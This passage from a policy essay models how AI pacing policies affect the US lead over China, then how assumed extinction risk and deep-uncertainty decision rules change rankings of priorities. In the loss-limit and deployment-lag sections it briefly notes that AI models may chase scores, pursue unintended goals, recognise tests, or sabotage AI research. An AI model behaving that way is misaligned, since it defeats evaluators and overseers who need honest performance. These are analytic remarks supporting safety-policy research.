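The next table compares a six-month release delay with an input limit that sets American companies back six months. It starts from a public lead of seven months. Counting unreleased models, the lead is nine months, because ChinaTalk adds about two months for the time that American companies already hold back their best models. For the responsive rival, the table assumes that half of Chinese progress depends on the American pace, and that a release delay sets Chinese companies back by its full length.

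| Policy | Public lead, fixed rival | Public lead, responsive rival | Lead with unreleased models, fixed rival | Lead with unreleased models, responsive rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Release delay | 1 month | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |

The two policies leave the same public lead if Chinese companies' progress is fixed. If their progress responds to the policy, the release delay does six months less damage to that lead than it appears to, and the input limit only three months less. This response is limited, because Chinese companies would fall no further back than their own compute would leave them, which is about 13.5 months behind the models that would have been public without the delay. A 12-month release delay would therefore shrink the public lead to 1.5 months.

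A release delay also does not slow the American frontier. A government worried about what companies do with unreleased models would still need an input limit, and ChinaTalk suggests that the two can be combined. It concludes that input limits would erase a sizable part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would probably preserve the lead and might widen it.

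### How closely China follows

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps Chinese companies, especially when a model is first learning to reason, but considers it far from the main source of their progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the effect of the campaigns Anthropic exposed is very mixed and hard to measure. If they are right, the fixed baseline and Amodei's limit are closer to the truth.

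Others credit Chinese companies with using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this explains much, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese inventions also help American companies.

The tie may already be weakening. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Chinese companies may find ways around these measures, and a company that hides its model's reasoning must still show customers the code the model writes and many of the actions it takes. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have drafted most in coding, which is also among the most useful skills for AI research and cyberattacks.

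Blocking distillation would widen the lead, perhaps to 13 or 14 months, but Chinese companies would no longer slow down when American ones did, because they would no longer be learning from American models. A seven-month lead allows 14 months of lost progress if half of Chinese progress depends on the United States, while a 13.5-month lead allows 13.5 months if none does. Assuming both the wider lead and a rival that still slows down with the United States would count the same advantage twice.

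Chinese companies might also change strategy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House and thought that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. Epoch AI also argues that a company can overtake only through its own innovations, although catching up first makes that easier. A long US slowdown could give more Chinese companies a reason to do original research, so their dependence might fall the longer the policy lasted.

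A compute limit could even speed up China's AI development. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If American companies bought fewer chips, some of the surplus might end up in data centres that rent to Chinese companies, unless export rules prevented it.

Because of such risks, AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that a US slowdown also requires serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to allow more time for managing risks.

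### A cap on research compute

American developers would respond to limits too, by doing more of whatever the rules left free. Larsen and Dean propose a stopgap that would instead control where compute goes, by capping the share used to make AI more capable at 15%. Their example is a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, the company would move most of its research compute to customers, safety research and checks for misuse. It would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

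Their estimate that the cap would gain about a year is rough, and a simple calculation shows how such a figure depends on the trend. Moving from 64% to 15% divides research compute by 4.3. If the company's total compute grows by a factor of g each year, its research compute ends up

log 4.3 / log g years

behind where it would have been. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, algorithmic progress depends on compute, so capability would fall behind by the same amount. If algorithms instead improve 3x a year whatever happens to compute, they make up part of the loss, and 3g replaces g in the formula.

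| Growth of total compute | Delay if algorithms depend on compute | Delay if algorithms improve 3x a year regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 25 months | 10 months |
| 4x a year | 13 months | 7 months |
| 5x a year | 11 months | 6 months |

A one-year delay is consistent with compute growing 4x a year and algorithmic progress depending on compute. The delay is shorter when compute grows quickly, because 15% of a fast-growing total soon exceeds 64% of the original total. It would be shorter still if AI assistance kept making each research chip more productive, as METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests it might. By IFP's conversion, the cap would also reduce the US lead over a rival whose progress is held fixed by just under seven months, which is about the entire lead.

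AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a deployment lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback from better models to faster research, and would delay when a model could first sabotage that research. Unlike the cap, which a faster trend weakens, the lag removes more ability when models improve quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one.

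### A limit on pretraining loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.)

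Pachocki argues that new abilities have tended to appear as loss has fallen. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Loss has remained informative since GPT-2, whereas tests of particular skills go out of date as models master them.

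How soon a limit would take effect depends heavily on which years' trend the baseline extends. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply in 2026. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected a limit of 0.70 to have no effect for many years, even though reasoning models were improving rapidly.

Jared Kaplan replied, according to IT之家, that reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal without changing the loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. For the same reason, a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

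Kaplan also expects developers to respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning. If the training tasks reward the wrong thing, models may learn to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. Anthropic's larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that kept base models small could therefore make the progress that continued under it less safe. However, larger models may also score better because they recognise tests more often. Kaplan prefers a mix of capability tests, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors and a delay before companies use new models to build their successors.

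Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. The disagreement is partly about how far reinforcement learning can go without better base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems under the limit. They also worry about cheating, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be very capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that the industry could improve, but they rank it below other ways of slowing AI.

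### When a limit ends

Each of these policies creates an overhang, and the kind of overhang affects how quickly companies catch up. Under a loss limit, researchers keep finding better algorithms that companies cannot yet fully use. Under a cap on research compute, companies keep the chips and can switch them back to research. Under a deployment lag or a release delay, the more capable models already exist.

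AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a company that stops and later resumes. It could catch up with the curve it would have followed without a pause, or it could resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between.

The ranking of two policies can reverse depending on how much lost progress a company regains after they end. Suppose that over one year a loss limit delays a company by eight months and a research-compute cap delays it by six. If both policies stay in force, the loss limit causes the longer delay. If both end after the year, the company under the loss limit can put its stored algorithms into one large training run and regain six of its eight months. The company under the cap gets its chips back but has missed a year of experiments, so it regains only two of its six. The lasting delay is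 then two months for the loss limit and four for the cap, and the cap ranks first. The two policies would tie if the company under the loss limit regained only four months.

The catch-up may itself also be dangerous. If the company regains those six months within three months, it makes nine months of progress in three, triple the normal pace. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a policy harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents. Governments can avoid much of the spurt by lifting a limit gradually, or by keeping it.

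Overhang has the opposite effect on the race with China. A company keeps most of its lead if it can catch up quickly after a pause, but not if it only resumes its old pace. But unused algorithms can leak, and a Chinese company that stole them and had no limit to obey could use them first.

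## Background risk and the ranking of long-term priorities

The baselines discussed so far cover a few years, or about a century in climate policy. Philosophers who compare priorities for the very long term need a baseline with no end date that gives the risk of human extinction in each century. A funder might try to prevent extinction, improve life for all later generations or help people alive today, and the assumed risk affects which of these ranks first.

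People who give priority to preventing extinction often think the risk is already high. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, where "existential catastrophe" means extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that under many assumptions, a higher risk makes prevention less important rather than more.

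### The constant-risk model

Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Adamczewski had used such a model in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017) to work out when the long term becomes overwhelmingly important.

Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

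v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does not change later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The policy therefore adds

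fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting extinction risk by a given percentage does not depend on the background risk, r. When r is high, the cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter in the same proportion. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2% risk.

Even a policy that eliminated this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century. In Thorstad's example, an action that reduces the risk by one trillionth adds a trillionth of that value. Lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

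If a policy instead cuts the risk r by an absolute amount d, it adds dv/r, so it is worth less when the background risk is higher. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

### Longer survival or better centuries

Suppose the funder could instead raise the value of every century by a share x, perhaps by founding better institutions that last. This adds xv(1 − r)/r. The two options tie when fv = xv(1 − r)/r, which gives a switching value of

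r = x/(f + x)

With f = 10% and x = 1%, the switching value is a risk of about 9% per century. If the risk is 20%, cutting it ranks first, with a value of 0.10v compared with 0.04v for improving every century. If the risk is 2%, improving every century ranks first, with a value of 0.49v compared with 0.10v for cutting the risk. Thorstad suggests that a high risk should also lower the value of other efforts to improve the long-term future. In this comparison, the higher risk greatly lowers the value of improving every century, while the value of a percentage cut in risk stays at 0.10v.

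The next table adds two other ways to reduce risk.

| Option | Value added, r = 20% | Value added, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the value of every century by 1% | 0.04v | 0.49v |
| Cut this century's risk by 10% | 0.10v | 0.10v |
| Cut this century's risk by two percentage points | 0.10v | 1.00v |
| Cut every century's risk by 10% | 0.56v | 5.56v |

A 10% cut removes two percentage points from a risk of 20% but only 0.2 points from a risk of 2%. A policy that removed two points in both cases would rank above the 1% improvement in both. Whether the reduction is proportional or fixed depends on the policy. A stockpile of protective equipment that would stop one deadly pandemic in ten removes a tenth of the pandemic risk, however large that risk is, while dismantling a particular weapon removes a fixed amount.

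The reversal also comes from comparing a permanent improvement with a risk reduction that lasts one century. If both were permanent, the 10% cut in risk would be worth more than 11 times as much as the 1% improvement at every level of r. The improvement is also worth less if it might not last. At a risk of 2%, it ranks above the one-century cut only if its chance of disappearing is below about 8% per century.

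This ranking does not change if the value of each century grows over time. Thorstad considers a future in which the second century from now is twice as valuable as the first, the third three times as valuable, and so on. A 10% cut in this century's risk then adds 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 5v at a risk of 2%. The 1% improvement adds 0.2v and 24.5v at the same two risk levels, so the ratios between the two options are the same as without growth.

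The ratios stay the same because both options multiply the value of the whole future. Improving every century by a fraction x multiplies that value by 1 + x. Cutting this century's risk, r, by a fraction f multiplies it by 1 + fr/(1 − r). Later risks and later growth change only the value being multiplied, so they cannot change which option ranks first.

### The time of perils

Many pessimists do not expect the risk to stay constant. Ord calls the present situation unsustainable and thinks humanity will either protect itself decisively within the next few centuries or probably lose its future. This baseline, in which risk is high now and very low later, is called the "time of perils", after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

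Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level, s, for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is always less than fv. The second term, which can be very large, is the increase in humanity's chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. Thorstad gives the following figures for a 10% cut in risk, assuming a 20% risk during the perils.

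| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 0.1v |

Under constant risk, the same cut is worth 0.1v. It becomes much more valuable only if the period of high risk is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

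The time of perils does not affect the choice between making centuries safer and making them better, because later risk cancels out of that comparison. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, the 10% cut in risk adds 16v and the 1% improvement adds 6.4v. The ratio is 2.5 to 1, the same as with a constant risk of 20%.

Changing the assumed background risk of extinction can reverse the ranking of long-term work and help for people alive today. Suppose a grant could either cut this century's extinction risk by one millionth of its level or fund a health programme that adds ten millionths of the value of one century. If the risk is constant, the health programme is worth ten times as much as the cut in risk. If two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 times as much as the programme. The two are worth the same when the later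 risk is about 1.6% per century.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Pessimists think existential risk is high because people have invented technologies powerful enough to destroy humanity. Future technologies will presumably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs an argument, and Thorstad finds the usual arguments inconclusive.

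Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how it would reduce the risk by so much. For example, greater unity could lead governments to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. That would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as important to India or China, which each have more than 15%. But Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a far larger change.

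Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed economic argument. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose, so a society that spends well moves resources from consumption to safety. In his 2020 model, risk may rise for several centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but doubts that the model fits the main dangers. In the model, risk comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because a method for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because each would prefer the others to pay.

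Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord estimates the natural risks at one in ten thousand this century, so removing them would hardly change the total existential risk, which he puts at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence that had killed everyone on Earth. Settlements light-years away might help, but not for many millennia.

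Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large gap because many pessimists attribute much of the current risk to AI, and some of them might expect the risk to fall once humanity is safely through AI's arrival.

### How likely the time of perils has to be

A baseline can affect a decision even if it is probably wrong. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. It would therefore not be enough to dismiss the time of perils by showing that the case for it is inconclusive.

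The effect of a 1% chance that risk will fall depends on how low it would fall. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% and a 1% chance that it falls after two centuries. The expected value of the 10% cut rises from 0.10v to only 0.26v if the later risk would be 0.1%, but to about 160v if it would be one in a million.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument about population in reply to Thorstad's work. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, the expected number is still 10^48. An objection that makes preventing extinction 100 times less valuable would hardly matter beside a number that large.

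In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad replies that 1% may be far too high. The versions of the time of perils that support the largest values combine four claims:

- The risk is now very high, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will fall within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low for a million or a billion years.

Countless equally specific stories about the distant future are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all be true. Thorstad wants direct evidence for this one before giving it even a small chance. Defenders of long-term priorities also answer doubts about population, ethics and decision theory by arguing that a small chance is enough when so much is at stake. Each use of this argument lowers the expected value by some orders of magnitude, and even 10^52 is large enough for only a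 limited number of such reductions.

Chappell answers in the comments that 1% was an illustration, and that the essay was meant to criticize the inference from "probably false" to "unimportant". That criticism is fair, but it leaves open whether the right probability is 1% or one in a trillion. This question now matters more than whether the time of perils is the most likely baseline.

Constant risk is an extreme prediction too. At 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting another million years is about one in 10^969. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on a time-of-perils model by the research group Rethink Priorities, notes that even a much smaller later risk of one in 10,000 each year leaves a chance of about one in 10^43. The comment compares this to assuming that no advanced civilisation can last.

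A reader of *Rule high stakes in, not out* points out that the future also stays enormously valuable if the risk falls gradually, in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of the century. If the risk is 20% in the first century, 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and so on, humanity has about a 5% chance of lasting a million centuries, and the expected value of those centuries is about 68,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would add about 1,700v.

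This gradual decline avoids Thorstad's objection to a rapid drop. But the risk would still have to keep falling for a very long time while technology advances, and the arguments about wisdom and wealth only weakly support that.

### Survival and the quality of the future

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) accepts that the long-term future matters enormously but argues that ensuring survival may not be the best way to improve it. The supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), approximates the value of the future as S × F. S, or Surviving, is the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing almost all of that value. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity gets through, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

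MacAskill's illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival (S) and a surviving future that is 10% as good as it could be (F). Eliminating the risk would raise S by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating the risk.

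In general, the ratio of the two potential gains is

S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S))

The ratio is one when S equals F, so Flourishing offers the larger potential gain whenever S is closer to its maximum than F is.

| Chance of survival (S) | Ratio if F = 10% | Ratio if F = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 171 | 19 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.25 |

Someone who thinks survival is likely but most surviving futures will be mediocre should see more room to improve the quality of the future than the odds of survival. The reverse is true for someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks the survivors would do fairly well.

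These ratios measure the gain from solving each problem completely. A funder also needs to know how much progress a given grant would make. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. People already want to avoid dying, and a single company or country can stockpile protective equipment. Few people are asking for better rules on how to use other solar systems, and making such rules may require agreement between many governments. MacAskill regards low tractability as the strongest argument against prioritizing Flourishing, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority.

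If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as Forethought roughly expects, the table gives the ranking directly. But if Flourishing is only ten times as neglected and a hundredth as tractable, its potential gain has to be ten times as large to tie with survival. With F at 10%, the two tie when the chance of survival is about 53%. Flourishing would still rank first under Ord's one-in-six risk, while survival would rank slightly ahead under a 50% risk.

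The estimate of S depends on what counts as survival. Forethought thinks that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, another intelligent species would probably evolve and build a civilisation. Human extinction would then destroy only part of the future's value, rather than all of it as the constant-risk model assumes, so preventing extinction would be worth less.

Multiplying S by F also leaves out a possible link between them. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, and the badly run world has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The averages are still a 20% risk and an F of 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, and the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9% of the best feasible one. In this example,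 the potential gain from Flourishing rises from 36 to about 185 times the gain from Surviving.

A footnote to *The Basic Case for Better Futures* extends this to later centuries. A world in which someone has just prevented a catastrophe probably faces a high risk every year, so its future is likely to be shorter as well as worse.

Higher risk could also be linked to a more valuable future. If computers can achieve far more with each operation than people now realise, AI might become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same resources. Preventing a catastrophe would then tend to save better-than-average futures. Forethought finds this argument weaker but admits that the question is debatable.

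## Choosing among policies without settling on one baseline

A funder may have to decide how to allocate money without knowing whether extinction risk will fall, and a government may have to choose between limiting compute and limiting research without knowing whether algorithms improve 3x or 6x a year. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which analysts don't know, or the parties to the decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely each future is or how to value the outcomes.

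Several rules let people choose a policy without settling on one baseline, but they often lead to different choices. Adding a third option to the earlier delay example shows this. Option A halves the logarithmic growth rate of compute, option B halves that of algorithmic progress, and option C cuts both by a quarter. Under C, total growth falls by a quarter however it is split between the two, so the capability takes a third longer to arrive.

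| Option | Delay if algorithms improve 3x a year | Delay if they improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| A: halve compute growth | 2.15 years | 1.21 years |
| B: halve algorithmic progress | 1.58 years | 1.71 years |
| C: cut both by a quarter | 1.85 years | 1.45 years |

### Weighting the baselines

The oldest rule is to give each baseline a probability and rank the options by their probability-weighted average result. With equal probabilities, A ranks first with an expected delay of 1.68 years, compared with 1.65 for C and 1.64 for B. A's lead is small, and B ranks first instead if the probability of the 3x baseline is below about 46%.

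C never ranks first by expected delay, whatever the weights. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would give an expected delay of 1.86 years in the 3x case and 1.46 in the 6x case, slightly better than C in both. C avoids the worst results, but a plain average doesn't account for that advantage. An analyst who values each extra month of delay less than the one before might prefer C, but only for a narrow range of weights. If the value of a delay rises with its logarithm, C ranks first when the probability of 3x is between about 50% and 54%.

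*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to derive the weights. Staff at the US Federal Reserve give policymakers a baseline economic forecast and several alternative scenarios, while a separate statistical model produces a full probability distribution for economic growth. Adrian and colleagues choose the weights that make the mixture of scenarios match that distribution as closely as possible. They also add a deliberately vague "backstop" scenario, which receives a large weight if the staff have left out risks that appear in the statistical forecast. They tried this on the staff's scenarios from December 2007, when a deep recession was beginning, and from December 2018, and found that both sets lacked a very bad outcome.

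This method takes the statistical model as given, and that model is itself a kind of baseline. Macroeconomists can test their models against decades of data, but estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that different reference forecasts could easily put the weight above or below 46%.

### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option there. In the 3x case A is best, so C's regret is 2.15 − 1.85, or 0.30 years. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed, needs no probabilities. The analyst chooses the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

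| Option | Regret at 3x | Regret at 6x | Largest of the two | Regret at 6x if algorithms slow with compute | Largest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

With the two original baselines, C ranks first under minimax regret because its regret is never above 0.30 years. A ranks first when a third baseline is added, in which algorithms improve 6x a year but their progress slows in proportion to compute growth. The delays in that baseline are 4.35 years for A, 1.71 for B and 2.40 for C.

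Adding a scenario moved the recommendation from C to A, although none of the original figures changed. People who adopt minimax regret to avoid arguing about the right baseline will therefore argue about which scenarios to include in the table. The added scenario doesn't need to be extreme, since A would already replace C if halving compute growth slowed algorithmic progress by about a quarter.

The probability of the added scenario does not affect this result, so an analyst who gives it a 1% chance of being true gets the same answer as one who is sure of it. Lempert and colleagues list this among the rule's known faults because an unlikely but extreme event can lead to a clearly unreasonable choice.

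The ranking also depends on which options are compared. Suppose that, with only the two original baselines, someone proposes option D, a research ban that causes a delay of 1 year in the 3x case and 2.2 years in the 6x case. D ranks last, with a largest regret of 1.15 years. But it raises the best achievable delay in the 6x case, so C's regret there rises to 0.75 and A's to 0.99. B now ranks first, with a largest regret of 0.57. Someone who wanted B could therefore make it rank first by proposing D, without intending to adopt D.

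Analysts sometimes divide regret by the best achievable result, reasoning that losing $100 matters more when the most you could have made was $200 than when it was $1 million. Here, C would still rank first with two scenarios and A with three.

### Meeting a standard in every scenario

The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for choosing the first option found that is good enough. With several baselines, this means choosing a policy that meets a set standard under every one.

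The earlier target assumes that defenses against the capability will be ready in six years. Option B meets it in both cases, but A and C miss it in the 6x case, C by about ten weeks. So B is the only acceptable option, whereas A ranked first by expected delay and C ranked first under minimax regret. Adding the scenario where algorithmic progress slows with compute doesn't change the result, because all three options meet the target in that case.

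Analysts can also start from a standard that a policy must meet and work out the conditions under which it would fail. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) illustrates this with a study of Boston's water supply. The researchers required a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year and calculated which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs fall short. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be "too dry" or "wet enough", which is much easier than forecasting the local climate in detail.

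The same approach works for the delay example. The capability takes at least six years to arrive if effective compute grows no more than tenfold a year. The next table gives the fastest algorithmic progress at which each option meets that condition.

| Option | If algorithms don't depend on compute | If algorithms slow in proportion to compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 2.5x a year | 2.5x a year |
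| A | 5x | 25x |
| B | 6.25x | 6.25x |
| C | 5.4x | 9.4x |

A government can now ask whether progress will stay below 6.25x a year instead of trying to predict the exact rate. It also needs to know whether algorithms depend on compute, because that determines whether A or B works over the wider range. Either way, B's margin is small, because one of the main estimates is about 6x.

This simple method treats missing the target by ten weeks the same as missing it by three years, and a slightly different target can change the answer. All three options would pass in every scenario if the defenses were ready after five and a half years, but none would if they took six and a half. Helgeson adds that a division of futures built around one policy may suit other policies poorly, as the different limits in the table illustrate.

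### Policies with a trigger

A government can adopt an adaptive policy, which changes when a measured indicator crosses a threshold, instead of committing permanently to one course. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. A government could limit the cost by selling extra emission permits whenever the permit price reached a ceiling.

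In the delay example, suppose a government adopts C for a year and measures algorithmic progress. It then switches to A if the underlying rate is below 4x a year and to B if it is higher. If the measurement is accurate, the delay is 2.11 years in the 3x case and 1.66 in the 6x case. The largest regret is about 0.04 years, compared with 0.30 if the government keeps C.

The benefit depends on how reliable the measurement is. A wrong switch leaves a regret of 0.54 years in the 3x case and 0.45 in the 6x case, both larger than the regret from staying with C. On average, the trigger still does better than C if it is right at least slightly more than half the time, but someone who wants to limit the largest possible regret would need much more reliable data.

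Another problem is that algorithmic progress may depend on compute. If it does, Option C itself slows that progress, so an underlying rate of 4x would appear as about 2.8x during the trial year. In the 6x case where algorithms slow with compute, the measured rate would be about 2.7x. The government would correctly switch to A, but by a margin far smaller than the error in any existing estimate. Switching to B by mistake would leave a regret of about two and a half years. A second indicator, such as the results of giving some research teams fewer chips, would make the trigger much safer.

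### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, combines several of these ideas. Analysts use it to look for a robust policy, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and when judged by several people's values.

The analysts list the available policies, the uncertainties outside the government's control and the measures of success. They build a computer model that connects these and run it for hundreds to millions of combinations. They then pick a policy with low regret in most futures and search for futures, or ways of valuing the outcome, in which it does badly. If they find some, they redesign the policy and search again, until they run out of ideas, time or money.

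Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One policy, Slight Speed-Up, made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point faster each year. They compared it with 15 alternatives across 121 scenarios, each combining a rate of economic growth with a rate at which pollution per unit of output would fall without a policy. Slight Speed-Up had little or no regret in almost every scenario when they used an index of living standards in rich countries. But when they used an index that covered the whole world and gave more weight to the environment, it did badly wherever the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. No policy that fixed the speed-up in advance did well on every measure.

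The analysts then designed policies that set environmental milestones and adjusted if the world missed them. These did better, but a wider search found futures in which they failed too. Adding a safety valve produced a policy that did well in nearly all futures. The analysts used probabilities only at the end, to ask how likely the few remaining futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

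A wide search guards against the risk that scenarios written by hand sound very different but cover only a small part of the range of possible futures. The study reproduced three well-known stories about the century: a conventional future, a collapse into "barbarization" and a "great transition" to sustainability. In the model, the conventional future and the collapse had the same underlying economic growth rate, 1.8% a year, and their rates of decline in pollution per unit of output differed by only half a percentage point. Policies that did well in all three stories could still have failed across much of the range.

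Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful scenarios, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. This is good advice if people then examine the scenarios that decide the result, as the method requires, and remove any that make no sense. If someone instead applied minimax regret mechanically, a single impossible scenario could determine the choice.

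A computer can search only the futures its model allows, so Lempert and colleagues rely on people to notice a missing relationship, such as the link between compute and algorithms, and rebuild the model.

### Whether anyone can avoid probabilities

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, object that these methods only hide the probabilities. If the goal is the longest expected delay, a government that chooses A over B is acting as if the 3x baseline had at least a 46% chance of being right. Leaving a scenario out of the table amounts to giving it zero probability. No probabilities would justify choosing C, unless the government valued delay differently. Bayesians think it would be more honest to state the probabilities and let others criticise them.

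One reply is that the probabilities come too early. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that organisations often can't express what they know as an agreed model or probability distribution, so methods that start from one are of limited use. Lempert and colleagues would use probabilities late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. A group that disagrees about the future of AI may find it easier to say whether the chance of 3x is above 46% than to agree on an exact figure.

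Other critics of the Bayesian view keep probabilities but don't require a single number. Helgeson describes theories in which a person's beliefs are a set of probability distributions. Suppose analysts agree only that the 3x baseline has a probability between 30% and 60%. A cautious rule ranks each option by its lowest expected delay within that range, which is 1.49 years for A, 1.57 for C and 1.63 for B. B ranks first, although A would rank first for probabilities in the upper half of the range. Analysts must still agree on the ends of the range to use this rule.

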